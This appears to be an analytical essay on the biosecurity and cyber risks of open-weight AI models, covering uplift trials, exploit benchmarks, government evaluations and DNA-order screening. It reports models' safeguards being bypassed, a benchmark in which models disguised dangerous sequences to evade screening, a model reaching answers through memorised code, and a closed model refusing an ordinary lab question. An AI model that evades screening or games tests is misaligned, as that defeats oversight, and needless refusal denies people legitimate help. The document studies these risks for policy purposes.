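*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

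Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three of the workflow's core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had more successes on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

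After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work, and as a group they had a higher completion rate on 21 of its 22 steps.

This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside experts and forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting 12% and 27%.

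The trial also didn't require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and might already know some biology.

### Why both results can be true

Tests written by experts give the model well-formed questions, whereas a beginner has to notice that there is a problem, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although many of the problems were visible. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

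The benchmark questions may also be tidier than real laboratory work. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI points out that this work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Most existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which is partly why OpenAI built a new one with 100 routine laboratory tasks.

So far this supports the argument that tacit knowledge is the barrier. But the models in the trial also gave a lot of wrong advice, which is a separate problem from participants' lack of manual skill. Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The paper concentrates on a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way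 to join them before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though four-fifths had failed at the laboratory work.

Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, almost twice the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished.

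That is probably too generous, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers one task out of five. But it attributes some of the failures to the models rather than the novices, and models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

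The trial weakens the tacit-knowledge argument in another way. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Some laboratory skills are evidently easier to learn than experts assume, though others remain difficult. Transformer reports that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI access can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this doesn't by itself show how many would have succeeded without AI. UK AISI said it hoped to publish more of these results.

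I think a 2026 model probably helps beginners in the laboratory more than a mid-2025 model did, but nobody has published a measurement of the difference. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as future work.

### What changes when the weights are open

Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, testing it with its refusals in place underestimates what it can do.

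OpenAI tried to measure the worst case during the extra testing that delayed gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at threat-related biological tasks and let it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High level. It was at most slightly more capable at biology than other open-weight models.

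This is a good test for a hub to ask for, because it covers the model an attacker could have as well as the one the developer published. The reassuring result is out of date, however, because it compared one model with the alternatives of August 2025, and newer open-weight models have come out since. The test also involved no laboratory work.

Reflection AI's trial of Beam is one of the few to test a 2026 open-weight model with human participants. The company recruited 20 people without scientific backgrounds. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. A specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

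The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial can't support a conclusion that strong. It had no group working with only the internet, so it didn't measure uplift over that baseline. An average, or a median of zero, is also the wrong measure, because a model that takes one beginner in ten most of the way to a good plan is dangerous even if it does nothing for the other nine. Even if Beam were exactly as helpful as Kimi K3, and each user had a 1 in 10 chance of such a result, there would be about a 35% chance that none of ten Beam users got one.

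Beam's lower score may also reflect its refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of a separate set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 and most of the other open-weight models refused no more than 35.9%. Someone who retrained Beam to stop refusing might get more help from it than the ten participants did.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means no material change compared with similar open-weight models. That may well be right, but the rating covers only what Beam adds to the risk from those models, so it doesn't establish that Beam, or Kimi K3, is harmless.

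Government testing fills little of this gap. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI had tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, programming, mathematics and scientific knowledge. CAISI reports that its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included a science benchmark with biology problems up to PhD level. A hub can infer from a good score on that benchmark that a model is useful to biologists, but not how much it would help a would-be attacker.

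### Do closed models already give the same help?

In mid-2025, the safeguards on closed models worked poorly. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of these models. An attacker who could get help that easily from a closed model had little reason to download an open one.

UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, it needed 40 times as much expert effort to break one model as it did to break another released six months earlier.

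Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work, which increases the benefit of open-weight models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biologist asked several models an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A colleague specialising in molecular biology graded the other answers, giving 85% to the best from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75% to the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but researchers who meet such refusals have a reason to want the weights. A hub that excluded every model with strong biological knowledge would take away a tool that biologists now use because closed models refuse their questions.

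### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

A developer could avoid much of this conflict by filtering documents about the dangerous parts of biology out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents about biological threats filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

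The protection failed when someone, or a search tool, gave the filtered model the missing dangerous information. Filtering therefore stops an attacker from getting that information from the model itself, but the model can still explain what the attacker has found elsewhere.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews this and later work. The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole scientific field, but they don't when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review, though the review reports the failures plainly and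 warns that enough retraining can undo any safeguard.

The two most important questions for a hub are whether filtering works in a model a hundred times larger and whether developers will do it. A model that large may infer the removed information from the harmless biology that remains. Reflection AI describes filtering for Beam that covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and it leaves filters tailored to particular harms to future models. A developer with virologists as customers has a reason not to filter, because it wants its model to be good at virology.

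If filtering works at scale, it suits neutral hosting better than any other safeguard, because it is built into the weights and copied with them. A hub could host a filtered model and restrict access to the unfiltered version. It would then have to watch for derivatives in which someone had restored the filtered knowledge.

### Biological design models

Besides language models, hubs host biological design models, which are trained on DNA, protein structures or similar data instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to predict what a change to a protein will do or to propose new proteins, and the same abilities could help someone alter a pathogen or toxin.

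According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of that name, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. So roughly one in seven of the highest-performing tools is both fully open source and high in misuse potential. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

A capability limit written for language models could miss nearly all biological design models. Such limits usually depend on how a model answers questions, whether it refuses, or how much it helps a beginner. A model that takes in one protein sequence and returns another can't answer the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test or refuse a request, and a beginner wouldn't know what to do with its output. Many design models are also small enough to fall far below the European Union's limit of 10²⁵ training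 calculations.

Design models also belong at a different capability level. They mainly help people who already have a laboratory and the training to use it, so they raise the concern behind the higher thresholds, which is expert work on new agents. To cover them, a hub would need to ask what kinds of sequences a model can produce, how well those sequences work and what data the model learned from, and very few people are qualified to judge the answers.

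The two kinds of model are also becoming less distinct. General models can now design proteins, as OpenAI showed with its closed GPT-6 models in November 2026. A language model can also operate a design tool for someone who doesn't understand it, so a hub that tested each model separately would miss what the two can do together. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out by itself. If automated laboratories become common, an attacker's lack of laboratory skill will matter less.

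### Screening DNA orders

Many pathogens are hard to obtain without ordering DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can stop an attack at the acquisition stage by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who is buying.

Screening could raise a hub's limit further if more suppliers took part. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, but only 80% of suppliers use it. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The harm from a model that helps amateurs would fall to 28% of what it would be without screening, so a model could help them about three and a half times as much before the harm returned to its old level.

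But attackers don't pick suppliers at random. If they can learn from the model or an internet search which suppliers don't screen, nearly all of the protection disappears. The last few suppliers to start screening therefore matter more than the many that start earlier, and a hub would be unwise to relax its limit just because most suppliers had agreed to screen.

AI can also help someone get past screening. In a Reflection AI benchmark, models tried to disguise ten dangerous sequences so that screening software would miss them but someone could still recover the originals. The benchmark scored each attempt from 0 to 100%. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2%, and all three AI judges gave one of its attempts full marks. Beam averaged 27.9% and did not refuse any of the requests.

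Kimi K3's 46% score is not its success rate at getting dangerous DNA past a real supplier, because nobody ordered any DNA, the models could test repeatedly against the software, and commercial systems may be better. But the benchmark measures an ability that a hub should treat differently from general biological knowledge. If a hub tolerates a model that helps amateurs because suppliers screen orders, that reason doesn't extend to a model that can also defeat the screening.

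Software that looks for known dangerous sequences may also fail to recognise one that has never existed before. And screening can't stop an attacker from using materials they don't need to order.

### Where open-weight models stand on the ladder

Current open-weight models have clearly reached the first level, helping with known tasks. They answer practical biology questions better than most specialists, and working biologists prefer them in some cases.

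Whether open-weight models have reached the second rung, where amateurs can make known agents, depends partly on whose definition a hub uses. OpenAI's High level requires meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, when people had the internet but no capable language models, much like the control groups in these trials. Closed models from mid-2025 greatly improved what novices could do at a computer, and in late 2025 UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The open-weight models of late 2026 are therefore very likely at least as helpful as those closed models with planning and problem-solving, and there is a strong case that they meet OpenAI's definition.

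Anthropic's lower threshold is harder to meet because it requires significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and with using it. No published trial has shown an open-weight model giving an amateur that much help, but it can't be ruled out. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A hub that applied the same caution to open-weight models of similar or greater ability would have to treat this threshold as possibly reached, and it would have no safeguards to add.

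There is little evidence about the fourth rung, expert help with novel agents. High scores on research problems suggest that open-weight models could be useful to a skilled team, but a test of 96 questions can't establish whether they replace a scarce specialist. The published trials don't cover models retrained to stop refusing, language models used together with design models, or people with some biological training working in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam.

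## How capable are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability in biology, because a real attacker would also work on a computer. They give a model some flawed software, let it try to break in, and check automatically whether it succeeded. By late 2026 the best open-weight models could build complete attacks on widely used software, and most estimates put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. But an attack has several stages, and each test covers only some of them.

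### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and attacking a network

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it misbehave. A researcher who finds one often writes a "proof of concept", such as a file that makes the program crash. This shows that the flaw is real and reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

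An end-to-end exploit is a complete, working attack built from a flaw, and it usually lets the attacker run commands on the target. Building one is much harder than causing a crash. Chrome, for example, keeps a web page's data in a walled-off area of memory, so an attacker who finds a flaw there still has to break out of that area.

After taking control of one computer, someone attacking a company typically has to explore its network, move to other machines and recover when something fails. That can take dozens of steps, but many don't need a new exploit if the company has left passwords in files or failed to update its software.

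Public tests mostly cover isolated skills, partly because few researchers have a realistic network of many machines to test on, according to Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *AgentCyberRange*. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, argues in *CyScenarioBench* that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way each step depends on earlier ones. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that when it gave GLM-5.2 a set of multi-stage attacks, the model often explored the target or managed an early break-in but never finished an attack.

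### The British evaluation of July 2026

AISI tested both isolated skills and a long attack on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

For the isolated skills, it used 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years of experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

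The long attack took place on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

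AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated network was an easy target. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, and AISI's experts had built in a route to the goal. A real company's network might have no such route, or the company might notice the intruder early in the attack. The result is therefore better evidence about small businesses with weak security than about banks.

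Some other limits could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. A model that lost track might get much further with better software for planning and keeping notes.

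### What an attempt costs

AISI also compared prices. At the developers' advertised rates, a run on the simulated network at the 100-million-token limit cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

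A model that costs less per run can cost more per successful attack. Suppose a model completes a network attack in 1 run out of 10 at $46 a run. Each success costs $460 on average. A better model that succeeds in 7 runs out of 10 at $85 a run costs about $121 per success. The weaker model is cheaper per success only if its price is very low, as DeepSeek's is, and only if it can succeed at all. Repeated failures are also riskier for an attacker in real life than in the simulation, since each one gives the victim another chance to notice.

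### The jump in building exploits

AISI warned that its July results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that closed models had made that spring. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release.

The largest leap was in building exploits. ExploitGym is the set of 898 tasks that OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. Both models had two hours per task, with some of the software's normal protections switched off.

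ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, leaves more of the protections on. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Software awards points for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw up to running any command the attacker chooses. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached that top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. In the standard setup, no other model reached it on any of them.

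Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but OpenAI made the leap too. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today.

Open-weight models were well short of this in early summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

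UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July. It earned 32% of the points on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same evaluation. But all of Kimi K3's points came from partial progress. It took full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. A hub that looked only at the overall score might have mistakenly thought Kimi K3 was more than halfway to Mythos Preview.

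Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, the one success shows that it can attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in.

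A hub's decision about Kimi K3 would therefore have depended on which stage it chose. A rule against models that can build a complete exploit for a modern browser would have allowed Kimi K3, while a rule against models that can carry out a whole attack on a weak network might have excluded it.

A government test can evidently be ready before a hub has to decide whether to host a model, provided that the developer offers the model as a service first. The two institutes published preliminary results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its developer, Moonshot AI, launched it as a service and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. In that time they could run only a few of their tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and finished its assessment 22 days after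 the release.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

Scores for finding known flaws can overstate a model's ability, because it may have seen the code before. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking it to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. Sometimes the memory supplied an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same. A model that spots a planted flaw by remembering the original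 code may be much less useful for finding flaws that nobody knows about.

Anthropic's own study concentrated on building exploits. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same percentages. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test. Mythos Preview's higher score on ExploitBench, 21 of 41, isn't directly comparable because it counts every flaw the model exploited at least once over several trials. An attacker who can keep trying will care more about that kind of count.

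In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but note that defenders can use the model too.

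Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, since a finding that a cheap rival is dangerous helps justify its own restrictions. But admitting that a downloadable model roughly equals Mythos Preview also makes Anthropic's product look less special. Findings from testers without a competing model are a better check on the conclusion.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It also achieved the strongest result Irregular had recorded for any open-weight model, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report.

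The independent results give less support to the claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American models, which would place it close to Mythos Preview. Irregular compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test. Astra is later and stronger than Mythos Preview, so this comparison shows that GLM-5.3 was far behind the best closed model in October, but not how it compares with the best one in April.

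CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 also helps explain why testers can disagree about safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to build an exploit when the task stated no such purpose. Someone who tested only the openly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards fairly good.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of hacking ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 Epoch put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. CAISI had put the same model four months behind.

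| Tester | Open-weight model | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 narrow tasks |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Simulated company network |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Several hacking tests combined |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | CAISI's assessment of hacking ability |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Index of hacking ability |

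The testers disagree partly because they measure different things. AISI found a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on its network, but it considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. If open-weight models are better at isolated skills than at long attacks, an organisation that mostly tests isolated skills will report a shorter lag.

The April leap probably explains some of the rest. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag by months. Testers can also get different lags from the same scores. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February, its successor scores 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 65 in August. One tester calls the open-weight model six months behind because it has overtaken only the February model. Another calls it four months behind because closed models first passed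 65 in April. A third draws a straight line between the two closed models' scores, finds that the line reaches 65 in late March, and calls the open-weight model four and a half months behind.

GLM-5.3 may be a case like this. Counted back from the release of its weights on 25 August, CAISI's estimate gives a date in late April, just after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's gives a date between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The estimates could therefore reflect a modest disagreement about whether GLM-5.3 falls just short of Mythos Preview or roughly matches it.

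The measured delay before a capability reaches open-weight models can also depend on the starting date. A developer may sell access to a model weeks before it publishes the weights, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without offering it to the public. To measure how long a dangerous ability stays out of general circulation, defenders should count from the day trusted defenders first get access to it to the day anyone can download an equally capable model.

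A hub that judged a model's hacking ability from its general benchmark scores could overestimate or underestimate it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the frontier in general ability, and that GLM-5.3 was further behind than that in hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which it estimated was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

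### What defenders did with the time

Defenders had 140 days, or 20 weeks, between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August. Z.ai provided the last 11 of them by holding back the weights.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview so that they could search critical software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. This supports the argument that restricting a model for a few months can do some good.

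But maintainers still had to fix those flaws. If they had fixed 90% of 10,000 flaws by 25 August, 1,000 would have remained. Even when a fix is available, people who run hospital equipment or factory controls tend to install it slowly.

Security patches can briefly help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a patch in their code before they send the update to users, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 published patches for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release. Each exploit needed one click from the victim. This was a controlled test, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, but Firefox has more than 200 million users.

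The test changes how defenders should use a head start, because finding more flaws is worth less if each repair gives attackers a few days to use a working model against an unprotected victim. Software makers could shorten that period by sending out the update on the same day they publish the repair, and they would have to do so for every repair after a capable open-weight model is released.

Anthropic expected defenders to have more time. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. It took 95 days if GLM-5.3 counts as such a model. If, as Epoch AI says, GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind, defenders had until the next strong release.

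### Kimi K3.1 Pro

That release came in the autumn. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On general benchmarks it was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December, 93 days behind the best closed models by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking, but still strong. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI gave these networks stronger security than its earlier ones, which partly answers the objection that the models it tested had been attacking easy targets. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched as a service about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released about five months after, so AISI concluded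 that the gap had broadly held while the abilities anyone can download had grown.

Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview. If it is at least as capable, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by November at the latest. In that case, even on the more cautious view of GLM-5.3, the head start that began in April lasted between 208 and 237 days, depending on when in November the weights were released.

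Open-weight models have now reached the third rung of the ladder, end-to-end exploits. GLM-5.3 demonstrated this with its attacks on Firefox, although it learned where to look from the published fixes. There is also a good case that Kimi K3.1 Pro meets OpenAI's High level for cyber, which a model can reach by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The main doubt is whether AISI's new networks were as well defended as a careful company's.

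There is no comparable evidence that any open-weight model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra had met by 1 September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI is uncertain whether the gap will stay the same, and another leap like April's could widen it. Still, a hub that wants a rule for models at the Critical level may have only a few months to write one.

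## Did serious harm follow when strong cyber models became downloadable?

The release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026 was a rough natural experiment, because researchers could compare what happened before and after it. For months people had warned about what attackers would do with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on some tests. By early December attackers had used open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, to break into banks and other companies. But the disaster some people predicted had not followed, and attackers preferred a cheaper, weaker model.

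### Warnings of disaster and warnings of more attacks

The strongest warnings date from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, collected three of them in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought that Anthropic and the podcast host Rob Wiblin had exaggerated, but found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable. Chmura made a more modest forecast the same month. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a warning, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

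| Date | Who | Warning | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | If such abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the fallout "could be severe" | Severe |
| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz | Attackers with Mythos would have unknown flaws in nearly all software, and "It would be chaos" | Severe |
| 10 April | Rob Wiblin | In the hands of criminals or hostile states, Mythos would be "an actual disaster" | Severe |
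| 28 April | Chmura | Attackers will exploit more known but unrepaired flaws in the coming months, raising the risk of large disruptions | More incidents |
| 22 June | Five Eyes leaders | Models that dramatically accelerate cyber threats are only months away | More incidents |

A rise in ordinary break-ins would be enough to prove Chmura right. Wiblin's warning would come true only if something much worse happened, though he gave no figure or deadline. One possible benchmark is NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukrainian businesses in 2017. It spread around the world and did over $10 billion of damage, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

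Saxe was already worried about GLM-5.2 before GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expected privately run open-weight models to help attackers write malicious software, run long scams with little supervision, and find "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. He also wanted people to stop concentrating on keeping the best models away from attackers.

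### "More or less fine"

On 6 October, 42 days after the release, Lambert argued that the severe warnings had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that "the world would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents by accelerating existing trouble, but not to a sudden jump in risk.

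Lambert also pointed out that public reports attributed most documented attacks involving AI to closed models, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), an article about the dispute. He admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

Six weeks without a disaster is weak evidence against the view that models like GLM-5.3 will cause about one a year on average. If that view is right, there is still an 89% chance that the first 42 days pass without one. Someone who started out giving equal odds to that view and to the view that the models will cause no disasters should still give the first 47%. If the first view had instead predicted a disaster every month on average, the chance of six weeks without one would be only 25%, and the same person should lower their estimate from 50% to 20%.

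By 5 December, 102 days after the release, the observer should have lowered the probability of a rate of one disaster a year to 43%, and of one a month to about 3%. This assumes attackers were ready on the first day. If they need several months to prepare, the quiet period is even weaker evidence.

Lambert's comparison with an open Mythos has another weakness. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000 flaws. If Mythos had become downloadable in April, attackers could have started looking for those flaws on the same day as the defenders. Little serious harm in the autumn therefore can't establish that the defenders' head start was unnecessary. Lambert could reply that many organisations hadn't installed the fixes by August, which would make the two situations more alike, though nobody knows by how much.

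### Black October

Later in October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The best known were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers found the decade-old pair, known as PHP2Shell, with the help of AI models, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026).

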